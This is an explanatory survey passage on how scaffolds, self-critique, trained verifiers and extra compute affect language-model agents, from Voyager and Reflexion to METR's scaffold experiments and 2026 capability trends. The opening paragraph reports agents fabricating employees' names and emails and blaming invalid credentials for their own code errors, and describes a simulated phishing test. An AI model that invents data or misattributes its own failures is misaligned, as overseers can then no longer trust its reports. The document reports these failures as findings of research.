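The transcripts contain the same failures AutoGPT's users had described. More than half of one agent's unfinished tasks ended in a repetitive loop. Another agent, asked to find a company's new employees, invented their names and email addresses. In a simulated phishing attack on a consenting student, the main agent delegated the research without mentioning the student's university, so the sub-agent researched someone else with the same name and the main agent wrote its email about the wrong person. Agents also blamed invalid credentials for errors in their own code. One agent tried to test a restart script by shutting down the program it believed was running it.

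Kinniment and colleagues warned against treating these results as a ceiling, because better scaffolds or further training might suddenly remove some of the failures. The released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version with less fine-tuning. The repetition may have been partly due to running all four agents at temperature 0, where the model always outputs its most probable token. Yao and colleagues had suspected the same setting of causing ReAct's loops. Later studies directly measured a separate problem, how errors accumulate over many steps.

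### Voyager and its library of working programs

According to AISafety.info, language models suit tasks with clean observations, fast feedback, a stable interface and a situation that fits easily into text. Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft better tools, comes close to meeting these conditions when a program plays it through code. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a Minecraft agent around GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. An interface gave the agent its inventory and surroundings as text, with no screen images, and ran the JavaScript programs it wrote.

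Voyager divides the work among several prompts, which *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later extension with image input, describes as three agents:

- The curriculum agent proposes a next task that suits the current inventory and the record of past successes and failures.
- The action agent writes a program for the task. The game's messages (such as a note that the player needs two more planks) and any error messages go into the prompt for the next version.
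- The critic agent reads the resulting state of the game, judges whether the task is complete and, if it isn't, suggests a correction.

If four versions fail, Voyager moves on to another task. If the critic accepts a version, the scaffold stores the program in a skill library, indexed by an embedding of its description. For each new task, the scaffold retrieves the five most relevant programs and adds them to the prompt, so new programs can call old ones. Retrieval works as it does in RAG systems, except that the library holds the agent's own working code.

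Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It made iron tools after 21 rounds on average, compared with 135 for a version of AutoGPT that Wang and colleagues rebuilt for Minecraft. ReAct and Reflexion, an early self-critique method, never made even a wooden tool. These ratios are rough because Wang and colleagues ran each agent only three times, AutoGPT's results varied widely, and the other methods were designed for text tasks. Voyager made diamond tools in one of its three runs.

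Wang and colleagues ran ablations on Voyager, removing or replacing one part at a time. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items found by 93%, because many tasks are impossible before the agent has the right materials. Removing the critic cut it by 73%, more than removing any other kind of feedback. The underlying model mattered about as much as these parts. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5, so using the weaker model cut the number by about 82%.

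Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages and the agent never reached diamond tools. Wang and colleagues also moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and set it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, but the library cut the rounds needed per task from about 26 to 36 down to about 18 to 21. The library made more difference to the success rate of the rebuilt AutoGPT, which succeeded in none of its 12 attempts alone and in 4 when it could use Voyager's programs.

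Voyager's critic reads the state of the game after the program has run, which may help explain why it contributes so much when self-critique alone adds no outside information. Checking whether an inventory contains an iron pickaxe is also far easier than judging whether a patch is correct. The critic still made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as proof that the agent had killed a spider. Wrongly rejecting a program only wastes an attempt, but if the critic had accepted a faulty one, the scaffold would have stored it in the library, where later programs could build on it.

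## Models that criticise their own work (from 2022)

Voyager's critic could check the player's inventory to see whether a program had worked. Most programming tasks have no such simple test, so researchers hoped that a model could find its mistakes by rereading its own answer. They reasoned that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions can be very hard, but a proposed set of values is easy to check, one condition at a time. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used small versions of this puzzle in their experiments for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They gave the difference in difficulty as a major reason to expect that a model could recognise mistakes it had failed to avoid, but warned that checking is not easier for every task.

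### Detecting a fault and describing it

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI wanted models to help people check the work of other models. They fine-tuned language models on human-written examples of three tasks: summarising one aspect of a text, saying whether a summary contained a flaw, and writing a critique of it. A single model learned all three, so any knowledge it could use to write summaries should also have been available for critiquing them.

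Readers found about 50% more faults in summaries when they could see eight critiques from the best model. When someone had planted a flaw, readers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

Saunders and colleagues also tried to measure how much a model can detect but not put into words. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing between the answers. The first used the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer contained flaws. The second used the model's written critiques, with a person (or, for the puzzles, a program) deciding whether each critique was valid.

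Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives two independent answers to each. Both answers are correct for 36% of questions, and exactly one is correct for 48%. The choice between them affects the score only in that 48%. If choosing by the yes-or-no judgement is right three-quarters of the time there, the score rises to 72%. If choosing by the critiques is right only 65% of the time, the score is about 67%. The judgement therefore adds 12 points and the critiques add about 7. The 5-point difference comes from faults that the model can detect but not describe.

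Both ways of choosing improved the results unless a model could not do the task at all. The yes-or-no judgement worked better than the critiques for summaries and the logic puzzle, while the critiques worked better for addition and a reading test. On summaries, the judgement's advantage was about the same for weak and strong models. Saunders and colleagues suggest that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques. A less interesting explanation they offer is that the model may have learned to recognise the style of less careful writers without finding any particular fault.

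This difference matters to a coding agent because a low score is reason enough to discard a patch and start again, but only a critique indicates which line to change. The larger models used critiques to improve their own summaries, while the smaller ones gained almost nothing. But even for the larger models, producing several rewrites without a critique and keeping the best one seemed to work better for a similar amount of computation.

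### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods from 2023 put self-critique into a loop without any further training. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used the same model M as writer, critic and editor:

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

Here x is the task, each p is a prompt with worked examples, and ‖ joins pieces of text. The model writes a first answer y₀, then feedback fb₀ on it, then a new answer. Each revision prompt contains all the earlier answers and feedback, which should keep the model from repeating a mistake. The process stops when the feedback calls for no more changes, or after four rounds. In one example, the first program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback is that this is slow and could be replaced by the formula n(n + 1)/2, which the next version uses.

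With Self-Refine, the share of programs that GPT-4 optimised rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its readability score rose from 27.4% to 56.2%, but GPT-4 also did the scoring, judging whether the variables had suitable names. Some of the gain in optimisation came from trying again. ChatGPT optimised 23.9% of programs in one attempt, 24.8% when it revised without feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback.

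These tasks involve improving code that may already be correct. On school maths problems, where the critic has to find an error, self-critique raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of problems. Madaan and colleagues report that the gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong.

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, added a way to get evidence by running code. For programming problems, their method works as follows:

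1. The model writes up to six tests from the description of the problem.
2. The model writes a program, and the scaffold runs the tests on it.
3. If every test passes, the scaffold submits the program.
4. If a test fails, the model writes an explanation of what went wrong. The scaffold adds this to the next prompt, and the model tries again.

Shinn and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. They used the original Python problems and versions translated into Rust.

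| Problems | GPT-4, one attempt | Reflexion | Share of programs wrong after passing their own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% |

On Python problems, the method achieved the best published HumanEval result at the time but did worse than a single attempt on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues blame false acceptance, in which a wrong program passes the tests that the model wrote for it. This can explain the lack of a gain but not the loss, because accepting a wrong first program leaves the score unchanged. Apart from chance differences between runs, the score can fall only if the model changes correct programs into wrong ones. That is plausible, since they report that 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests were correct.

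On the 50 hardest Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt. With written self-critique but no tests, it solved 52%, because it kept editing programs that were already correct. With tests but no self-critique it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so these figures are rough, but they suggest self-critique helped only when it had a test result to explain.

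### Knowing when an answer is wrong

A few months later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied what self-critique achieves without outside information. They gave each model a question, asked it to review its answer, and repeated the question with the review in the prompt. In one version, the scaffold used the answer key to stop as soon as the answer was correct. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

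| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Some simple algebra shows why the key makes so much difference. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct. Suppose a revision breaks a correct answer with probability b and fixes a wrong one with probability f. The accuracy afterwards is:

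a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Revision raises accuracy only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before revision, f is the fraction of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b is the fraction of correct answers it breaks. At GPT-4's 95.5% accuracy on the maths problems, f would have to be more than 21 times b. With the answer key, the loop revises only wrong answers, so b is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Even random changes would then raise the score on a multiple-choice test.

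GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a correct one wrong than fixed a wrong one. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often seemed relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards one of them. The harm was smaller in newer models. GPT-4-Turbo lost between half a point and three points after two rounds of self-critique, depending on the prompt. Half a point was one question out of 200, so for that model the safer conclusion is that self-critique did not help.

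Some earlier gains had depended on access to the correct answers. On questions that required several Wikipedia passages, Reflexion's scaffold had used those answers to tell the model when to try again. This objection does not apply to Reflexion's programming results, where the signal to retry came from running tests.

Huang and colleagues raised a different objection to one of Self-Refine's results, on a task that required writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts. The feedback prompt gave fuller instructions than the original prompt. When they put those instructions in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8% with a single answer, and self-critique reduced this to 75.1%.

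They also compared critique with asking the model the same question repeatedly. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each maths problem for two rounds produced nine answers per problem and scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. A fair test of self-critique therefore has to compare it with a method that gets the same number of attempts.

The source of the feedback matters more than the act of reflection. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports in its survey of the field that where self-correction works, the signal usually comes from a tool, from running the code or from special training. It also cites work by Tyen and colleagues, who found that models can repair an error if someone shows them where it is but cannot find it themselves. For programming, *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) cites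 a study by Olausson and colleagues among the evidence that models often fail to identify and explain errors in code they wrote.

### Testing the old code as well as the new

An agent repairing a repository can check its patch by running code as well as rereading it, but it often has to write the test itself. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how much such checking helps on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with hidden tests used to check whether a patch is correct. They kept the model and scaffold the same and changed only how the agent used additional attempts.

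| Procedure | Bugs fixed | Agent steps per bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.8% | 219 |
| Repeated self-verification | 36.8% | 1,029 |
| Independent retries | 44.2% | 591 |
| Eight samples | 46.8% | 1,179 |
| Search with tests on patched and reverted code | 52.8% | 503 |

In repeated self-verification, the agent submitted a patch and then audited it up to three times. During each audit, it could read the repository, run tests and revise the patch. It fixed 184 bugs, compared with 189 for a single attempt. The difference is too small to count as harm, but the agent used more than four times as many steps for no benefit. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. Independent retries took fewer steps and fixed 37 more bugs, because a new attempt was not tied to the earlier patch.

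An agent that misunderstands a bug report can put the same mistake into both the patch and the test, as with the misread date in the invoice program. Adding more tests based on the same misunderstanding is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

Mohsin and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by running each test twice, once with the patch and once without it. In the invoice example, a test with the date 25/04/2026 passes both times, because the old helper already read that date correctly. The test never triggered the bug, so the patch scores zero and the search abandons that location in the code. A test with 03/04/2026 fails on the old code and passes on the patched code. The patch then scores 1.0, or 1.2 if the project's existing tests also pass and the new test executes the changed lines. A score of 1.0 or more can end the search.

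The second run of the test is the most valuable part of the procedure, but it doesn't account for the whole result, because the full procedure also tries different locations and approaches for the repair. When Mohsin and colleagues removed the second run, the share of bugs fixed dropped from 52.8% to 47.4%, close to the figure for eight ordinary samples.

The second run catches tests that check nothing relevant, but it does not correct a misunderstanding. Suppose the agent decides that every date should start with the day. Its test fails on the old helper and passes on the new one, but the import from the American bank still breaks. The two runs show that the patch changed the behaviour the test measures, but other information is needed to tell whether the change was right.

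### Training a model to verify

Developers also responded to the weakness of self-critique by training models to critique and correct work. OpenAI followed its work on summaries with CriticGPT (2024), a model that points out bugs in code to human reviewers. In the same year, Kumar and colleagues published SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Self-Correction Illusion* treats training for self-correction this way as separate from prompting an ordinary model to reconsider.

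Mohsin and colleagues used this method to teach their agent to write more demanding tests. For each training bug, the agent wrote a patch and a test. The training software then produced faulty variants of the patch, for example by shifting a boundary or changing a value. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote others. The software used the benchmark's own tests to confirm that these variants were wrong and also collected wrong patches from other attempts at the same bug. The score for a test was:

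V = (wrong programs detected ÷ all wrong programs) + 0.5 if it detected all of them − penalty

A test lost 0.5 points if it accepted a wrong patch from the agent, or 0.25 if it rejected a correct one. A test that detected six of eight wrong programs but accepted a wrong patch would score 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. One that detected all eight and judged the patch correctly would score 1.5. A correct patch earned a separate 3 points, so a wrong patch with a good test could never outscore a correct one.

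Mohsin and colleagues checked the results on 270 bugs kept out of training, although they had used those bugs in their earlier study of search methods. Reinforcement learning raised the verifier precision of an agent already fine-tuned on example repairs, the share of patches accepted by its tests that were correct, from 26.8% to 41.7%. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches that passed, fell from 27.0% to 12.6%, and the share of bugs fixed on the first attempt rose from 35.2% to 43.0%.

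Some of the improvement came from adding assertions, the lines in a test that compare a result with the expected value. The median test contained none before reinforcement learning and 11 afterwards. Better tests also helped without better patches. When Mohsin and colleagues combined the untrained patch writer with the trained verifier, the share of bugs fixed rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

Even so, a precision of 41.7% means more than half of the accepted patches were wrong. Precision depends partly on how many of the candidates were correct to begin with, so it would differ for a better patch writer. The tests rejected 91% of wrong programs with the kinds of fault used in training, but only 74% of the wrong patches that other systems had produced in real attempts. On SWE-bench Pro, a different set of repair tasks, reinforcement learning raised precision only from 21.0% to 24.7%.

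Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a verifier that reads the full record of an agent's run, including commands and their output, then explains and gives a verdict on whether the agent succeeded. It does not write tests. GPT-5.5 prepared training examples by comparing successful and failed runs on the same problem and describing how they differed. The verifier learned first from these explanations, then from a larger set of runs in which it earned a reward when its verdict matched the test results.

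Accuracy on 43,445 new runs rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. About 66% of the runs were successful, so a verifier that always answered "yes" would have been as accurate as the model was after the first stage. But that stage raised the share of failed runs the model caught from about 0.3% (51 of 14,704) to 62%. The final verifier caught 64% and approved far more of the successful runs than the model did after the first stage. It still let through more than a third of the failures, and on one of the three groups of problems it was less accurate than a constant "yes". Hu and Chong took all their runs from one coding model in one scaffold.

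A critic can also learn to write feedback that another model can use. In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from a model trained to write mathematical proofs, because such models learn to divide a problem into smaller goals. They rewarded it when its critique led a separate coding model to a program that passed more tests. In one case, the coding model had to count three-digit even numbers made from given digits and wrongly included 022. Ordinary feedback discussed the program at length without pinpointing the error. SCOPE's critic pointed out that the first digit must not be zero, and the coding model fixed that condition.

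On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the coder scored 20.6% alone, 33.1% with Self-Refine, 36.6% with Reflexion and 39.4% with SCOPE. Some of Self-Refine's large gain may come from having another attempt, because the 20.6% is for code written without any feedback, so the gain does not necessarily conflict with the results on reasoning. SCOPE's lead over Reflexion was narrow, as it fixed 19 programs that the coder had got wrong and Reflexion fixed 16.

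Maimon and colleagues trained models to predict a program's output without running it. They first trained the models on step-by-step explanations made from records of real program runs, then rewarded correct predictions. The first stage raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on a standard test of this skill from 48.5% to 75.5%. A model trained in both stages could write several solutions to a problem, predict their outputs on the example tests and submit the one most likely to pass. This improved results on competition problems by up to 5.5 points. The models ran no code while choosing, but they could compare their predictions with the expected outputs given in the problem descriptions. A vague bug report may not provide expected outputs.

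None of these results shows how well a leading model verifies its own code. The agent that Mohsin and colleagues trained has 30 billion parameters, and so does SWE-Critix, which Hu and Chong had not yet compared with frontier models. Mohsin and colleagues found similar benefits from training at 7 and 14 billion parameters, but the pattern may not continue in much larger models. In the 2022 experiments on summaries, faults became harder to spot as models grew, but the models' ability to criticise their own work improved faster. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this to hold in general. Harmful revisions also matter more when the model is a stronger coder. If 90% of its patches are already correct, self-critique raises that share only if it fixes wrong patches at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks correct ones.

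## How much training compute the additions are worth (from 2023)

A ten-point gain on a test of Wikipedia questions can't be compared directly with a ten-point gain on bug reports, because one test may be much harder to improve on than the other. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, which was the extra training compute that would have produced the same gain. They surveyed fourteen additions of five kinds:

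- **Tools:** teaching a model to use a calculator, a browser or a store of text. Retrieval falls under this heading.
- **Prompting:** showing the model solved examples, or asking it to reason step by step (chain of thought).
- **Scaffolding:** programs that pass information between several calls to a model. This includes agents and most forms of self-critique.
- **Solution choice:** producing several answers and picking one.
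- **Data:** fine-tuning on better examples.

### Converting a score into compute

The compute-equivalent gain takes four steps to calculate:

1. Measure the score p of a model that used training compute C, without the addition.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the addition.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the addition would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

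Step 3 is the difficult one. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they searched published results for a small model with the addition that beat a larger model without it. Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train and GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10^23. Toolformer did better at arithmetic and dates, so its tools were worth at least a 20-fold increase in training compute on those tests.

Where they found no such pair, they sometimes used the slope of the scaling curve. For example, a verifier trained on human judgements of every step in a mathematical solution scored 8 points higher than one trained only on final answers. A model with 200 times as much training compute had scored 20 points higher, so if scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

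| Addition | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Arithmetic and dates | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Retrieval added to a finished model (RETRO) | Predicting Wikipedia text | over 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1 times |
| Chain of thought | School maths | about 9 | none | up to 10 times |
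| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | School maths | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

In the headline of their summary, Davidson and colleagues report that some additions match 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. Later in the summary, they give a typical range of 5 to 30 times. The cost figure covers only the compute needed to adapt the model. It excludes staff time and the higher inference compute in the last column, which the user pays for again with every answer.

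A gain can also be expressed in years of compute growth. If training compute grows g-fold a year, a gain of G is worth ln G ÷ ln g years. Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the survey, estimates that training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 5-fold gain is worth one year and a 20-fold gain about 1.9 years. Slower growth makes each addition worth more time. The 125-fold increase by 2030 that Bengio and colleagues consider possible would, over four years, be about 3.3-fold a year, making a 20-fold gain worth 2.5 years. These figures measure progress on one test. Adding a calculator, for example, does not bring forward the other improvements that a larger training run would have produced.

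### Why the estimates are probably too high

The gain of 43 for retrieval comes from the Wikipedia test, where RETRO benefited from overlap between the test and the model's retrieval store. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of 8 to 17 on general web text, and they found almost no gain on two other tests. They kept the highest figure from each test unless they had a reason to reject it. They also warn that researchers tend to choose tests on which their method does well, and that a high figure may only mean that extra training compute barely improves scores on that test.

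The estimate for chain of thought depends heavily on which models and tests are used. The figure of 9 comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. More data would have made that model stronger and the gain smaller. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the calculation meaningless. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of 9 equals 16 months of growth, while gains of 1.2 to 2 equal between six weeks and five months. Part of the difference comes from the tests, since most of the newer ones involved less mathematics.

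Davidson and colleagues suspect that several additions together are worth much less than the product of their separate gains, because returns diminish when they help with the same task. For Toolformer's tools, chain of thought and the verifier, that product would be 20 × 9 × 26, or nearly 4,700 times the compute. Suppose a calculator would fix 20 of a model's wrong answers and a verifier would also fix 20, but 15 of these are the same answers. Together they would fix 25, not 40. DeepMind's AlphaCode, which solved competition programming problems, is a real example. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters. Three of the six steps slightly lowered the share of problems solved, which went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%.

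It is also unclear how the gains change as models improve. Davidson and colleagues noticed that larger models often benefit more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools at all. But in the retrieval experiments of Fang and colleagues, the factor fell to 2.9 at the largest training budget.

The measure mostly doesn't work for coding agents. A bare model can't open a file or run a test, however much compute went into its training, so no value of C′ exists for many of the tasks an agent performs. Davidson and colleagues could estimate the gain for one agent, LATS, because it was tested on HumanEval, which requires only short functions that a bare model can also write. GPT-3.5 in the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 without it, which suggests a gain of more than 10, at about 80 times the inference compute. On HotpotQA they estimated a gain of about 400, assuming that a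 tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a slope based on only two models. If it added 20, the gain would be about 90.

### How much came from the scaffold

In 2024, METR measured the effect of such additions by running agents built on several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including repairing servers, building small web services and answering hard science questions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point performance had levelled off.

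| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, simple scaffold | 5% |
| GPT-4 as of June 2023, simple scaffold | 30% |
| The same model with METR's best scaffold | 38% |

The first increase came from OpenAI's post-training and was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best scaffold. The second came from METR's own work, which included better prompts, more tools, and a reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose among eight possible actions at every step. The second increase was not statistically significant. AutoGPT and a version of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so a poor scaffold can also lower performance.

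METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to add much to a model whose developer has already trained it well for agent work. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained model, which may exaggerate the first increase. It also lacked full access to GPT-4, so OpenAI might have achieved more than METR did in the second step.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a forecast partly on these results in *Situational Awareness* (2024), citing both the range of 5 to 30 and the rise from 5% to nearly 40% in METR's experiments. He called such improvements "unhobbling" because he thought they released abilities that a model already had. He expected more compute and better algorithms to have the effect of about 100,000 times as much training compute by the end of 2027. Unhobbling would add to that and turn chatbots into agents that could work like remote employees.

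About three-quarters of the rise he cited came from OpenAI's own training, though. That fits his argument, because he counted post-training as unhobbling, but it is little evidence that outsiders could do the same with a clever scaffold. He also expected large gains from models that spend many more tokens thinking about a problem. That forecast has held up better, since reasoning models appeared a few months later.

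Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment for SaferAI, tried to extend the survey into a trend over time but found the data too thin for a forecast. They called their estimates very rough and the "average task" behind them ill-defined. They wanted experiments on how additions combine before anyone relied on such a forecast.

### Spending compute on each answer

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use more compute each time it answers. Repeated sampling is the simplest way. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is:

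1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99%. Davidson and colleagues report in their survey that the smallest AlphaCode model, generating a million candidate programs per problem, beat a model with about 100 times its training compute that generated only a thousand.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts help. One open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real bugs with a single attempt at each. With 250 attempts, at least one was correct for 56% of the bugs, while the best system limited to a single attempt fixed 43%. But the 56% relies on the benchmark's own tests to find the correct patch, and a programmer with a new bug doesn't have those tests. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, 10,000 attempts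 included a correct answer more than 95% of the time, but majority voting and reward models stopped getting better at selecting one after a few hundred attempts.

A small calculation shows why picking the answer limits the gain. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct. A verifier checks the attempts one at a time, always accepting a correct one and sometimes accepting a wrong one. The scaffold submits the first accepted attempt. The table gives the chance that the scaffold submits a correct answer.

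| Share of wrong answers the verifier accepts | 1 attempt | Up to 10 attempts | Up to 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 84% |
| 10% | 5% | 27% | 34% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

As the number of attempts grows, the chance rises toward a limit of p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f), where f is the false acceptance rate. With f at 10%, the limit is 34.5%, because the scaffold is likely to accept a wrong answer before it reaches a correct one. The agent that Mohsin and colleagues trained to write better tests still had a false acceptance rate of 12.6%.

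The table is also optimistic, because it gives every problem the same chance of success. If half the problems have a 10% chance and the other half none, the average for one attempt is still 5%, but no number of attempts will solve more than half the problems.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked how best to divide a fixed amount of inference compute. On easier mathematics problems, it helped more to have the model revise one answer repeatedly, since its first attempt was usually close. Harder problems needed a wider search over different approaches, guided by a verifier. Choosing the method by difficulty took about a quarter of the compute that best-of-k sampling needed for the same results. A small model could then beat one 14 times as large on problems the small model already sometimes solved.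 On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped little, and a larger model was a better use of compute.

Whether sampling takes less compute overall than training a larger model depends on how often people use the model. The verifier that chose among 100 answers let a small model beat a large one that took 26 times as much compute to train. But each answer took 200 times the small model's usual inference compute, compared with about 26 times for the large model. On the figures given by Davidson and colleagues (300 billion training tokens and about 200 tokens per answer), the small model uses less compute in total until it has answered roughly 650 million questions. A company should train the large model only if it expects to answer far more than that.

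Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, use the extra compute within a single attempt, on long chains of reasoning that they are trained to produce through reinforcement learning. Users can often choose how much reasoning to pay for. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, rates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 43 on its Intelligence Index at the lowest setting, 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at the maximum, so most of the improvement comes from the first step up. The average task costs $1.42 at the lowest setting and $6.24 at the maximum, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

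### The trends in late 2026

Outsiders can no longer track the growth of training compute closely, because leading developers publish little about it. OpenAI has not disclosed even the number of parameters in GPT-6 Astra. The resulting gains in performance are easier to track with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Two points on the scale are fixed, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

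Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Its later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, separated reasoning models from the rest. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best models without reasoning training had gained 6 a year up to February 2025. By then the trend for reasoning models was already about 8 points higher, which is more than a year of progress at the slower rate.

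In that data, comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models comes close to an experiment, because DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, by training V3 further, mostly with reinforcement learning. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap. The further training therefore raised the score by about as much as a year of progress did among models without such training.

The timing fits the idea that reasoning caused the acceleration, but does not prove it. Epoch AI says only that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and its estimated turning point, April 2024, is five months before the first of them. Developers were also changing other parts of their training at the time. The size of the acceleration depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability*, a critique of such measures, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from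 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. A doubling in points per year therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ability grew twice as fast, though Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the length of task that agents can finish, predicts that the faster growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of spending on compute. A developer can increase that part tenfold without much effect on the total budget while it is small, but once it is large, it can grow only as fast as the budget. In late August 2026, the best model in Epoch AI's data scored 162.5, against 165.0 on the trend line, but that shortfall is within the expected variation.

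### What a completed task costs

More reasoning and more attempts raise the cost of each task, and researchers disagree about whether agents are becoming cheaper relative to people. The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether costs are growing faster than the length of the tasks. If so, part of agents' apparent progress comes from spending more, and the best agents are becoming less competitive with people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that costs are rising because the tasks are longer. It estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time, and that this percentage has not increased.

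That percentage leaves a wide margin, but it doesn't include the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. If one attempt costs 3% of a person's fee and half the attempts fail, each success costs 6% on average. If a person also has to check every attempt, and each check takes a fifth of the time they would need to do the task, the total rises to 46%. Cheap agents save much less when people still have to review their work, which gives companies a strong reason to drop the review.

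Price per token is a poor measure of what the additions are worth. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. It needs fewer tokens to reach a similar score on the Intelligence Index, but still costs more overall. On an index of coding agents, it matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at a lower cost.

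METR (2026) has proposed a measure, the expenditure horizon, that includes both the quality of an agent's work and its cost. It is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure suits problems with a score that can improve gradually.

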